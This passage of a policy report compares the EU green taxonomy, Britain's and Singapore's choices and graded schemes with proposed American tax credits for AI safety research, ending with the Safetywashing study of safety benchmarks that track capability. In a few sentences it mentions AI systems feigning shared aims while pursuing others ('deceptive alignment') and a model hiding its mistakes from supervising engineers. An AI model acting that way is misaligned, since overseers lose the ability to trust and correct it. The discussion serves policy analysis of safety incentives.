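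Accountancy Europe supported the research-only figure but not the voluntary one, which would cost money to prepare and might go unused. BETTER FINANCE, which represents individual investors, objected that a research-only figure would reveal little about sectors such as infrastructure, where maintenance can greatly improve environmental performance. It suggested adding a few clearly defined costs for those sectors. Both groups have a point, since a railway can cut its energy use by maintaining its track and trains well, but a single figure that mixes track repairs with laboratory salaries is hard to interpret.

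A research-only figure would also make taxonomy-related research much easier to see. At present, a company that cuts its laboratory budget and spends the money on repairing its wind turbines may report the same aligned opex as before. The Commission, which now has to decide, plans to finish its review of the reporting rules in the first quarter of 2027 and bring the new ones into force in the third, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ESG* (2026).

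### The deal on fund disclosure

The provisional deal of 19 November 2026 on the SFDR would replace the labels that the market had improvised with defined categories. Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) lists three: "sustainable" for funds that contribute to sustainability objectives, "transition" for funds that invest in companies or projects on a credible path towards sustainability, and "ESG basics". According to Proskauer, the Commission's original proposal made each category voluntary and required at least 70% of a fund's portfolio to support its strategy. This differs from 70% taxonomy alignment, which hardly any broad fund could reach.

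The main dispute before the deal was about oil and gas companies in transition funds. The Council and Parliament's economic committee both wanted to admit companies that expand fossil fuel production if at least 20% of their yearly investment was aligned with the taxonomy. The committee would also have required these companies to invest more in green activities than in new fossil fuel projects over three years, according to a WWF press release in EUbusiness' *ECON committee backs smaller SFDR scope* (2026).

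Suppose an oil company invests €10 billion a year: €2 billion in aligned wind farms, €5 billion in new oil fields and €3 billion in maintaining old ones. It would pass the 20% test but fail the committee's extra condition. Eurosif (2026) objected that a company still developing new oil fields cannot credibly claim to be in transition just because some of its capex goes into renewables. Eurosif's objection is to weak criteria, since the company's 20% figure could be accurate.

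Such a rule would also make false claims more tempting. If only 19% of the oil company's capex were aligned, its managers would look much harder for another €100 million of spending to classify as green, and auditors would have to examine the last percentage point more carefully than the rest.

A company claiming a tax credit for AI safety work would classify its own spending in the same way, and every dollar it counted as safety work would increase its credit. Much of that spending would be salaries, and a researcher may spend Monday testing a model for dangerous behaviour and Tuesday making it more useful to customers. An accountant can confirm that the company paid the researcher but may not be able to tell which of the work was for safety. Auditing such claims therefore matters as much as defining safety work well. Legislators could require companies to record projects and working time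 as the work is done, reasonable rather than limited assurance for large claims, and random checks by technical experts with access to the research.

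## Britain's decision against a taxonomy, and proposals for graded lists

In July 2025, the same month the Commission first simplified the EU taxonomy, Britain decided not to write its own. Earlier governments had promised one, but the Labour government elected in 2024 began by asking whether it was worth having.

### What the Treasury asked and heard

The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, ran a consultation from 14 November 2024 to 6 February 2025. It asked whether a taxonomy would add to existing policies for steering money into the move to net zero and preventing greenwashing. It also asked how people would use the list, whether it would help high-emission companies change, and how to measure its success. The Treasury did not publish a draft list for comment.

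According to HM Treasury's *UK Green Taxonomy Consultation Response* (2025), 150 organisations and individuals replied, including 59 from financial services and 25 from energy and nuclear power. The Treasury judged 45% of the replies positive and 55% "mixed or negative". It did not separate the mixed replies from the negative ones, so the figures don't show whether most respondents opposed a taxonomy. Many said they could endorse only the principle of a taxonomy until they saw a design.

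Companies and investors disagreed about how much a list would matter. Some companies in energy, nuclear power and waste expected it to affect their ability to raise money, and their opinions of it depended on how they thought it would classify them. Many financial firms expected little effect, because a label does not make a project less risky or more profitable. The investors' view is probably more reliable, since they make the investment decisions, and the EU's figures on aligned investment don't prove it wrong.

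Respondents also wanted things that are hard to combine. Two-thirds asked for a list aligned with the EU's, but many had serious concerns about it. Many also wanted a much simpler list, but half wanted it to cover activities in transition, which would make it longer.

Of the respondents, 64% supported in principle at least one of the uses suggested for a taxonomy, but far fewer gave a specific example. About 8% thought the data could help the financial regulator approve fund documents, and 6% thought a taxonomy would be useful for bonds that finance particular projects. The Treasury pointed out that bond issuers already had private frameworks for this.

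### The decision and its critics

The Treasury found no compelling evidence that a taxonomy would achieve either goal in a proportionate way. It also expected the list to need constant maintenance, which would take time and staff from policies more likely to work. It preferred new company reporting standards based on international ones, and transition plans, in which a company sets out how it will cut its emissions. For greenwashing, it pointed to the financial regulator's fund labels and rules against misleading claims. Respondents also favoured government roadmaps for individual sectors.

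Most of these alternatives apply to a whole company, fund or sector. A power company's transition plan might commit it to halving its emissions by 2035, but an investor would still need a standard for gas plants to judge whether one of the company's gas plants is green. Respondents told the Treasury that no other policy directly replaces such standards, and this is the best argument against the decision.

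The climate think tank E3G's *UK Green Taxonomy Consultation Response* argued before the decision that a list would guide investment, let the government track green investment across the economy and clarify what a credible green investment is. Without a list, somebody would have to provide that clarity in another way. The chartered accountants' body ICAEW's *UK Green Taxonomy* (2025) supported a simple list that drew on lessons from the EU's difficulties. The UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association, whose members manage £19 trillion, called the decision "disappointing", according to Not Ltd's *Government ditches plan to stop businesses ‘greenwashing’ by scrapping green taxonomy*.

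If Britain had a list, 40% of respondents wanted it to be voluntary. But companies with little green business could then have chosen not to report, and investors would have seen figures mainly from greener companies.

One of the Treasury's reasons for deciding against a taxonomy was that investors could already use others, including the EU's. Britain is therefore a weak example of a country managing without a list.

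### The case against a yes-or-no label

Many respondents thought a list with only "green" and "not green" would do little for companies that were improving. Zetzsche and Bodellini, financial lawyers at the University of Luxembourg, develop this criticism in *Addressing the ‘winner-takes-all’ character of sustainability taxonomies* (2023), arguing that a binary taxonomy identifies the best performers and puts everything else in one category.

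They give the example of a new building that meets all the demanding energy criteria, but whose showers use 9 litres of water a minute when the limit is 8. It fails the harm test and ends up in the same category as a fossil-fuel power station. An accountancy firm, which has almost no environmental impact, also ends up in that category.

Investors then have to find out for themselves which of the "not green" activities are nearly green, harmless or very dirty. That costs money, so Zetzsche and Bodellini expect investors to invest too little in companies that are improving and to bid up the price of the few investments with the label. A heavy polluter that could halve its emissions also gets no recognition unless it reaches the threshold.

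The last point is slightly overstated for the EU taxonomy. A company can count capital expenditure as aligned if it is part of a plan to bring an activity up to the green standard, even while the activity's revenue doesn't qualify. But the plan has to reach that standard, so spending on an improvement that falls short of it still doesn't count.

Zetzsche and Bodellini propose a score from 0 to 9 instead. Their example is electricity from renewable gases and liquids:

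| Score | Life-cycle emissions per kilowatt-hour | Harm test and minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Below 100 grams | Passes both |
| 8, 7 or 6 | Below 100 grams | Fails the harm test (8), the safeguards (7) or both (6) |
| 5 | 100 to 120 grams | Passes both |
| 4, 3 or 2 | 100 to 120 grams | Fails the harm test (4), the safeguards (3) or both (2) |
| 1 | Environmentally neutral activities, such as teaching | Not applicable |
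| 0 | Above 120 grams | Not applicable |

A letter A after the number means the company has a strategy for improving, and a B means it has none. A plant scored 8A is low-carbon but harms another objective, such as biodiversity, and the company has a plan to stop the harm.

The score contains more information than a label, but a single number requires weighing failings that have little in common against each other. A plant that emits 90 grams, damages a wetland and fails to meet labour standards scores 6, while one that emits 110 grams but leaves the wetland unharmed and meets labour standards scores 5. EU law avoids this comparison by requiring an activity to pass every test.

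The additional boundary is also hard to place. The middle band ends at 120 grams in the scorecard but at 150 in the accompanying text. Zetzsche and Bodellini acknowledge that more categories mean longer legislation, and that binary lists have some political advantages. If classification depends only on whether an activity is green today, a heavy polluter gains nothing by promising to improve later.

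### The Platform's amber and red categories

The Platform on Sustainable Finance had already proposed a graded list in March 2022, the month in which the Commission formally adopted the gas criteria. Platform on Sustainable Finance's *The Extended Environmental Taxonomy* (2022) recommends adding four categories to the green one:

- Harmful activities that can improve and urgently need to.
- Intermediate or "amber" activities, which do no significant harm but don't make a substantial contribution either.
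- Activities that will always be harmful, such as mining coal for power stations, and need an orderly closure.
- Activities with a low environmental impact, such as hairdressing and legal advice.

The Platform needed few new thresholds because the harm criteria could separate red from amber. For electricity, amber would run from 100 grams of life-cycle emissions per kilowatt-hour to 270 grams of direct emissions.

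Spending on an improvement would generally count as an amber investment if it took an activity out of the red category and kept it out. With the harm limit for power plants at 270 grams, a gas plant that cut its emissions from 350 grams to 260 could qualify, but one that only reached 300 would get no recognition. The plant would then have to keep improving, because the Platform expected the thresholds to fall. In its illustration, the limit for power plants drops to about 10 grams by 2040. The company would need a plan, normally lasting no more than five years, and would report its progress annually.

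Some of the harm criteria were unsuitable for this purpose. One required companies to ensure that "peat extraction is minimised", which didn't specify where harm begins. Others only repeated existing law, so a company could move from red to amber just by starting to comply with it. The Platform thought such changes should still count, because they might need finance and the environmental benefit was the same. That is logical for a classification, but it would be strange to use public money to reward companies for no longer breaking the law.

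Most respondents to the Platform's consultation favoured some kind of extension. The main opponents were companies that feared "blacklisting", meaning that a red label would make it harder to borrow, even to pay for improvements. They wanted to test the existing taxonomy first. Other companies thought a clear definition of harm would help them plan and protect them from investors' conflicting demands.

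The Commission thanked the Platform for its work, according to the pensions trade magazine IPE, but did not add the categories to the law. In June 2023 it issued a non-binding recommendation on transition finance. It is unclear why it went no further. The timing was poor, because companies had only just begun to report under the existing rules. The Platform also thought that making companies report amber activities would probably require Parliament and the Council to reopen the regulation itself. By 2025 the EU was trying to reduce reporting. The idea remains in the revision of the EU's fund disclosure rules, which includes a "transition" category.

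### A gas plant and a coal plant in Singapore

Many respondents to the British consultation admired Singapore's working traffic-light system. When Singapore's central bank launched it, the bank's head, Ravi Menon, said that most taxonomies were "leaving out the bulk of economic activities that are in-between" (ESG Today's *Singapore Launches Taxonomy to Define Green and Transition Activities Across Key Sectors*).

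Under MAS's *Singapore-Asia Taxonomy for Sustainable Finance* (2023), green activities have near-zero emissions or are on a path that limits warming to 1.5°C. Amber activities are not on that path but are moving towards it, or are making large short-term emissions cuts. Everything else that the list covers is "ineligible", which does not always mean harmful. Amber normally applies only to existing facilities, and in most sectors it ends in 2030. Amber activities that are not green by then become ineligible.

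If a company built a gas plant emitting 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, the plant's revenue would not qualify, because new power projects have to meet the green limit of 100 grams. But the taxonomy assesses some investments separately from the plant, so the company may be able to use an amber bond to finance turbines that can also burn hydrogen.

Singapore has practical reasons for this exception. It has little room for solar panels and not much wind, and gas provides over 90% of its energy, according to Eco-Business' *Can Singapore’s new taxonomy fill the regulatory vacuum in ‘transition finance’*. MAS acknowledges that a turbine able to burn hydrogen cuts no emissions until somebody supplies the hydrogen. Its taxonomy cites the "CCS-ready" coal plants of about a decade earlier, which were designed for carbon capture equipment that was never installed.

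A coal plant due for early closure is harder to classify, because it may stay just as polluting until it closes. The benefit comes from the years it would otherwise have run. If a plant emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and closes in 2035 instead of 2045, it avoids 40 million tonnes. If other coal plants on the same grid replace half of its electricity, the reduction is only about 20 million tonnes.

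Singapore's graded system uses a pass-or-fail test for its most difficult case, the early closure of coal plants. The 2023 consultation proposed to keep these closures outside the traffic lights, according to *Coal to Green Transition*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. A closure would be eligible for transition finance only if it met all of the criteria, one set for the plant and another for its owner. Sustainable Investor reports that in the final version, clean energy on the same grid must fully replace the plant's electricity, and the plant needs a plan for a just transition, which normally covers the effects on workers and local people.

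Its neighbours use the same colours differently. The taxonomy of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, can classify a coal phase-out as green if it finishes by 2040. Its amber category allows new coal plants installed as late as 2027, according to *The new ASEAN Taxonomy incorporates a ‘coal phase-out’ classification* (2023). Indonesia classifies coal plants as green if an international programme has selected them for early retirement. Coal plants that supply industrial sites can be amber if they start operating before 2030 (Eco-Business' *Indonesia’s sustainable finance taxonomy is Asia’s ‘least stringent’*).

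### Would an amber category have settled the gas dispute?

The table shows how each system would treat a new gas plant that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour and has a plan to change fuel.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| EU criteria since 2022 | Green, if it stays within its emissions budget and meets the other conditions |
| Platform's proposal | Harmful, though spending to bring it below 270 grams could count as amber |
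| Zetzsche and Bodellini's scorecard | 0A, if the same bands applied to fossil gas |
| Singapore | Not green, though hydrogen-ready equipment could count as amber |

None of the three graded systems would have satisfied the ten governments that campaigned for gas. Even the most efficient gas plant the Platform knew of emitted 316 grams, so an ordinary new plant would have started in the red category. The governments would then have had good reason to attack the 270-gram limit instead of the 100-gram one.

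They would also have asked what advantages an amber label would bring. If public banks and state aid rules had treated amber almost like green, the argument would have moved to amber's lower boundary. If amber had brought no advantage, the governments would have kept demanding green. Indonesia's list suggests that an amber category does not always keep coal out of the green one.

An amber category would still have helped with the complaint that the taxonomy called gas green, and investors who wanted only green activities could have relied on the green label. The dispute would mostly have moved to the boundary between red and amber, but a mistake there would have damaged the taxonomy's credibility less than a mistake about what is green.

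Companies can disclose their emissions and plans without an official list, but a tax credit needs a definition of AI safety work because officials have to accept or reject each claim. The credit could still have more than one rate, such as 10% of the cost of work on the list, and 20% if the company also publishes the results and lets independent experts check them. A dispute over $1 million of spending at either boundary would then involve $100,000 of credit, compared with $200,000 under a single 20% rate. The higher rate should depend on facts that officials can verify, since nobody can measure how much a given project reduces risk.

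## American proposals for an AI safety tax credit

A two-page memo published by an advocacy group in March 2025 and a 2026 law review article both propose how an American tax credit for AI safety could work. The memo defines safety work by listing eight research topics. An earlier draft of the article favored starting with broad categories of spending and refining them later.

### The memo of March 2025

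In *AI Security Tax Incentive*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that commercial pressure leads AI companies to put rapid development ahead of safety research. Its main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing budget to a new safety team, then disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2024, another OpenAI team reportedly rushed safety tests of the GPT-4o model to protect the company's market lead.

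The choice of a tax credit was partly political. Axios reported that the group was asking Republicans, who had almost no interest in new AI rules, to put the credit in the 2025 reconciliation package. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending laws by a simple majority, which Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider a major advantage of tax measures over other AI policies when Congress is gridlocked. Congress passed the package in July 2025 without the credit.

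Under the proposal, a company could claim 25% of its qualifying spending on these conditions:

- The research falls within one of eight areas: AI governance, AI security, AI safety, bias and fairness, AI alignment, transparency, data privacy, or human-AI collaboration.
- The company spends more on such research than it did the year before.
- It publishes the findings, with redactions for security where necessary.
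- It maintains a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers matters such as how it assesses risks, protects its systems and responds to incidents.

The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, would run the credit. They could consult other agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on definitions and eligibility. The credit would expire after ten years.

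Each area has a one-line description. "AI safety", for instance, means investigating robustness and fail-safe mechanisms. No area specifically covers testing models for dangerous abilities, although the memo gives rushed testing as an example of the problem. A developer would probably have to claim such tests as risk management, which falls under governance.

### Changes in the later explanation

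The group later published a longer explanation, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which rewords two important parts of the proposal.

In the memo, "bias and fairness" covers methods for identifying and reducing discriminatory outcomes. The later version calls the area "fairness" and covers methods for ensuring that "all users enjoy comparable benefits". Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects more loan applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Research on correcting this fits the memo's definition, but it may not fit the later one, because the user is the bank and not the rejected applicant. Research on helping a voice assistant understand more accents easily fits the later definition, though a company might do it even without a tax credit, to win customers. Haykel gives no reason for the change, but the new wording may have been more acceptable to Republicans.

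The second change replaces the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its own document, with a "Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's name for a similar one. The new version also requires if-then statements, in which a company states what it will do if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has added safeguards.

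These statements are the closest the proposal comes to a risk threshold, but the company chooses the threshold, and neither version makes the credit depend on the company keeping its promise. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had public frameworks. The companies most likely to claim the credit would therefore have had little to change, much like forest owners who already had a management plan.

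### What $40 million of research would earn

Haykel illustrates the credit with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. At 25%, this gives $10 million. Haykel then calls the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. Exempting income from tax is worth much less than a credit, because the company saves only the tax it would have paid on that income. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%:

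| Incentive | Tax Matrix owes | Tax saved | Saving as a share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $210 million | – | – |
| $10 million credit | $200 million | $10 million | 25% |
| $10 million of income exempt from tax | $207.9 million | $2.1 million | 5.25% |

Both documents call the incentive a 25% tax credit, so the larger saving is probably intended. A bill that followed the worked example would provide only about a fifth of that saving.

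A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit would not help it that year. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, which means the government pays it in cash, or letting the developer transfer it to another taxpayer.

The rule on the previous year's spending also needs clearer drafting. In the Matrix example, the 25% rate applies to the full $40 million, so a company that spends even slightly more than it did the year before gets the credit on all its safety spending. Congress could instead apply the rate only to the increase.

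| Last year's spending | This year's spending | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $40 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $39 million | $40 million | $10 million | $250,000 |
| $40 million | $40 million | $0 | $0 |

If the credit covered all spending, Matrix could earn $10 million by adding $1 million to its budget. A company that spent $40 million every year would get nothing, while one that alternated between $30 million and $50 million would get $12.5 million every other year for the same total spending. Crediting only the increase would reduce this reward for shifting spending between years, and averaging the baseline over several years would reduce it further. Neither change would ensure that the credit caused additional spending, because a fast-growing developer would probably exceed its old budget anyway.

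The company also calculates the figures for both years, so it would have a reason to define safety research narrowly for the baseline and broadly for the claim.

### The research credit that already exists

American companies can already claim a federal tax credit for research in general, and the memo's credit would complement it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* explains that research must pass four tests to qualify. One requires the research to aim at a new or improved "business component", such as a product or process, with better function, performance, reliability or quality.

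Work on making a chatbot more reliable could pass that test, but a study of why AI systems deceive people might not, unless the company could connect the study to something it sells or uses. A safety credit could therefore support useful research that the existing credit leaves out.

The memo and Haykel also do not specify whether rented computing would count towards the safety credit. For experiments on large models, this could matter as much as the list of topics. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to widen the existing credit's rule on rented computing, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) agrees that the current rule may exclude some modern research.

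### A credit, certified products and repayment

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 paper by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel in the *SMU Law Review*, proposes a larger scheme. They argue that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because developers keep the profits while the public bears the gravest risks. Ordinary regulation is hard to pass when policymakers see AI as a race with China and expect rules to slow only American firms. A tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

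The scheme would offer a credit for safety research, give incentives to customers who buy secure AI products, and recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) compares the research credit with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983's credit for drugs that treat rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed which projects they spent it on, and hundreds of these drugs later won approval. Arbel hopes a safety credit would similarly influence where research directors assign their next team of engineers.

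The Orphan Drug Act is a better model for the incentive than for the definition of eligible work. A drug qualifies only if the Food and Drug Administration designates it as a treatment for a rare disease, generally one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. AI safety has no equivalent number that officials can check. The Act also protected approved drugs from direct competition for seven years, so the tax credit explains only part of the Act's success.

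A credit at the memo's rate of 25% would also have a limited effect on the imbalance between capabilities and safety spending. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on capabilities and $100 million on safety. If it puts the entire credit back into safety research, it can spend about $133 million on safety at the same net cost. The ratio of capabilities to safety spending then falls from 50:1 to 37.5:1.

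Arbel suggests giving customers a credit of perhaps 10% on what they pay for certified AI services. Certification would cover properties such as robustness to attacks, safeguards against misuse and resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. American customers of foreign developers would get the credit only if those developers met the same standards. Arbel cites energy-efficient appliances as a precedent, because foreign manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American tax advantages.

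Certification would need a pass mark for each property, just as the taxonomy needs thresholds. Arbel accepts that comprehensive criteria may not exist yet, and would begin with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. This part of the proposal could also cost far more than the research credit. If a certified developer sold $10 billion of services to eligible customers, a 10% credit would cost $1 billion a year, 100 times what Matrix would receive for its research. Much of that money would subsidise customers who would have bought the same service anyway.

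Recapture depends more directly on results than the other parts of the proposal. Under this provision, a company would have to repay its tax benefits if its AI systems caused significant safety failures, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the 2025 draft. Eyal also uses recapture in a separate paper, *Taxation as Public Hedging*, which Harpaz (2026) reviews in *SSRN Review & Roundup*. *Taxation as Public Hedging* includes a model bill that ties innovation incentives to companies' environmental, social and governance performance.

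Under recapture, a company would repay no more than the benefits it had received, unless the law added interest or a penalty. If Matrix claimed $10 million a year for five years and its system then caused $1 billion of damage, it would repay at most $50 million. A careless developer that had never claimed any benefit would repay nothing.

The 2025 draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, dealt with this through escalating tax penalties for companies that broke safety standards. The 2026 article presents three mechanisms instead of four and no longer includes separate penalties. Dropping them makes the scheme easier to defend against the charge that it would hold back American firms, but it also removes most of the pressure on developers that don't want the credit.

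### Telling safety work from safetywashing

According to Arbel, the most serious objection to a research credit is that genuine safety investment is difficult to separate from general capability development. Companies can engage in safetywashing, presenting ordinary capability progress, or work with little effect on risk, as progress on safety.

The proposal would tie the credit to spending that officials can verify. According to Narotzki, the draft's categories included alignment research, testing against attacks, methods for interpreting AI decisions, and training staff in secure design. Arbel adds that the 2026 article includes attestation and audit mechanisms. The draft would also have used penalty revenue to fund independent research and better safety benchmarks, which could have made later claims easier to judge. Narotzki reports that the authors still expected verification to be difficult,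 partly because tax officials may lack the necessary expertise.

Arbel also doubts that companies would go to much trouble to cheat. They already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputation.

This is a good answer to the worry that companies would divert money, but they could gain more easily by relabelling existing work. Suppose a developer already spends $100 million on making its models follow instructions. If it classified this as alignment research, a 25% credit on all qualifying spending would bring in $25 million for little more than the cost of the paperwork. The developer might believe the label, since a model that follows instructions better can be both safer and easier to sell.

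### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill for an AI safety research tax credit. The closest bills would pay for training. Representative Josh Gottheimer's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) would create a tax credit for training workers in AI. Representative Ted Lieu's broader *American Leadership in AI Act* (April 2026) reportedly includes a tax break for employers that train staff in cybersecurity. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes a package with a 50% credit for such training. Cybersecurity training can reduce some risks from AI, but these bills would not pay for research on making AI systems themselves safer.

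Much of the wider tax debate is about taxing AI companies. Faivre and Cen cite Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use. *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) is another proposal to steer AI through tax incentives.

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists many other AI bills in Congress, on subjects such as fraudulent advertising and child sexual abuse material. In September 2026, senators from both parties were preparing a broader safety bill, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). Two weeks later, Nix's *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (2026) reported little agreement among lawmakers on what to do.

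### The proposals compared with the taxonomy

The last column combines the 2026 article with details from the 2025 draft and Arbel's essay.

| Component | EU taxonomy | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Eyal-Cohen and Arbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Six environmental objectives | A general aim of safe and reliable AI, with eight research areas | Safer AI systems, with broad categories of safety spending |
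| Thresholds | Criteria for each activity, with numbers where possible | No threshold for reducing risk; spending must exceed the previous year's | Safety standards for certified products |
| Do no significant harm (DNSH) | A test for each of the other objectives | No test of the research; the company publishes a safety framework | Repayment of tax benefits by unsafe developers |
| Verification | Company reports, with outside verification of some criteria | Enforcement by the IRS; outsiders can assess published findings | Attestation, audits and product certification |
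| Review date | Regular reviews, at least every three years for transitional activities | The credit expires after ten years | Product requirements updated once or twice a year |
| Drafting body | The Commission, with advice from the Platform | The Treasury and IRS, which may consult NIST and others | Product standards from bodies such as NIST or ISO |

The largest difference is in the harm row. A company must pass the taxonomy's harm test before it can call an activity green, whereas recapture takes back the credit after a developer's system has failed. The memo has no harm test for the research itself. A company could claim the credit for publishing a study of how to break a model's safeguards even if the study made attacks easier, unless officials used the security exception to keep the details private.

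The ten-year expiry forces Congress to decide whether to renew the credit, but it does not ensure that the definitions are reviewed before then. Officials could update them sooner, but the memo does not require it, so the definitions could stay unchanged for a decade.

### Topics and effects

The memo's eight areas serve roughly the same purpose as the taxonomy's descriptions of activities, which determine only whether an activity is eligible. For the European vehicle makers and transport companies in EY's sample, a benefit for all eligible turnover would have covered more than six times as much turnover as a benefit limited to activities that passed every taxonomy test.

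The memo defines "human-AI collaboration" as research on effective ways for people and AI to interact. This could include a study of how doctors can notice more of a diagnostic system's mistakes, but also a study of how to make programmers use a company's coding assistant for longer. A company could publish the findings of either study and claim 25% of the cost, though only the study of doctors is aimed at reducing harm.

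Even the study of doctors might fail, for instance if its new display made them trust the system too much. Failed research can still be useful, so a good definition should be based on the risk the researchers were trying to reduce and whether their method could detect a reduction.

Work labelled as safety can also weaken oversight. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) catalogues technologies that supporters say improve safety, privacy or fairness but that can also help companies avoid existing rules or shape future ones. For instance, a company might develop a privacy tool and then argue that regulators need not inspect its data because of it. The tool would fall under the memo's area of data privacy even if it protected no one.

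The memo's other conditions only partly make up for this. The baseline concerns the amount of spending, and the safety framework concerns the company as a whole, much like the taxonomy's minimum safeguards. Publication is more useful, because outside experts can read the findings and judge whether the research was worthwhile, but under the proposal the credit does not depend on their judgement.

A broad list also makes each dollar of useful work more expensive for the government. If a company claims a 25% credit on $100 million of spending, but only $40 million went to work that could reduce risk, the government pays $25 million to support that $40 million, an effective rate of 62.5%.

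### Leaving the detail to agencies

The group would probably reply that a two-page memo is the wrong place for technical criteria. The memo leaves the definitions to the Treasury and the IRS, just as Parliament and the Council left the taxonomy's criteria to the Commission. Expert agencies can also revise a definition faster than Congress can pass a law.

Simplicity also has value, because a small company can quickly see whether its work fits one of eight topics, while makers of solar panels had to trace chemicals through long supply chains. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file taxes and the government already knows how to audit them, so even small firms can often comply without a new team. The 2025 draft makes a related argument for starting with broad categories. As Narotzki explains, waiting for perfect measurements would favour capability research, which continues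 in the meantime.

These are good reasons not to put every criterion in the statute. But Faivre and Cen's case for simplicity depends partly on taxing things officials can measure without settling disputes about definitions, such as electricity use. A safety credit can't avoid such a dispute, because the definition of safety determines who gets the money.

The EU legislators also gave the Commission much more guidance than the memo gives the Treasury. They set the tests that an activity must pass, listed eleven requirements for the criteria and made the Commission consult the Platform. The memo lists eight topics and gives the Treasury the option of consulting specialists. Officials could write a strict test of risk reduction, or no such test at all, and still follow the memo.

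American courts may also allow officials less freedom than the EU's General Court allowed the Commission. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If the Treasury refused a credit for the coding assistant study, the company could argue that "human-AI collaboration" plainly covers the study and that the Treasury had added a condition Congress never passed. Congress could prevent this by requiring evidence that the work is likely to reduce a specified risk and expressly giving an agency the power to decide what evidence is enough.

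## Three kinds of AI safety work put through the taxonomy's tests

The eight research areas in the American memo describe what AI safety work is about, but officials would still have to write the tests for deciding which projects qualify. Training models on human preferences, interpretability research (explaining a model's internal workings) and testing models for dangerous capabilities are useful trial cases because each is hard to judge for a different reason.

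Under the taxonomy's approach, each activity needs a description, a test of substantial contribution, a "do no significant harm" (DNSH) test and a rule on proof. For AI safety work, the contribution is a reduction in risk. The harm could be easier misuse or faster growth in AI capabilities, which leaves less time to make AI systems safe.

### Looking for AI's gram of carbon dioxide

The taxonomy's 100-gram limit works because a tonne of carbon dioxide from a gas plant in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from a cement works in Spain. Officials can add up emissions, set a total for the EU and work out what a new plant may emit. They can't add up AI risks this way. One model might help a novice make a poison, while another hides its mistakes from the engineers who supervise it, and there is no common unit for measuring both risks.

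In principle, expected harm could be the common unit. If a disaster would kill a million people, a project that cut its yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.1% would save an expected 1,000 lives a year. But nobody can measure either probability, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on who made it.

The practical alternative is to use what researchers can measure. The obvious candidates are scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) for the contribution test and measures of a model's general capability for the harm test.

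### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark is a poor basis for a tax credit if models do better on it simply because they are larger. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first systematic attempt to find out which benchmarks have this problem. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
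2. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
3. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

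The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. In the sample the researchers list, it ranges from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

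The table gives some of their results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
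| Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. Correlations with the amount of computing used in training were similar, at 83.1% for TruthfulQA. A company could therefore expect to raise its TruthfulQA score with a larger training run and no safety research, then advertise the result as progress on truthfulness, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

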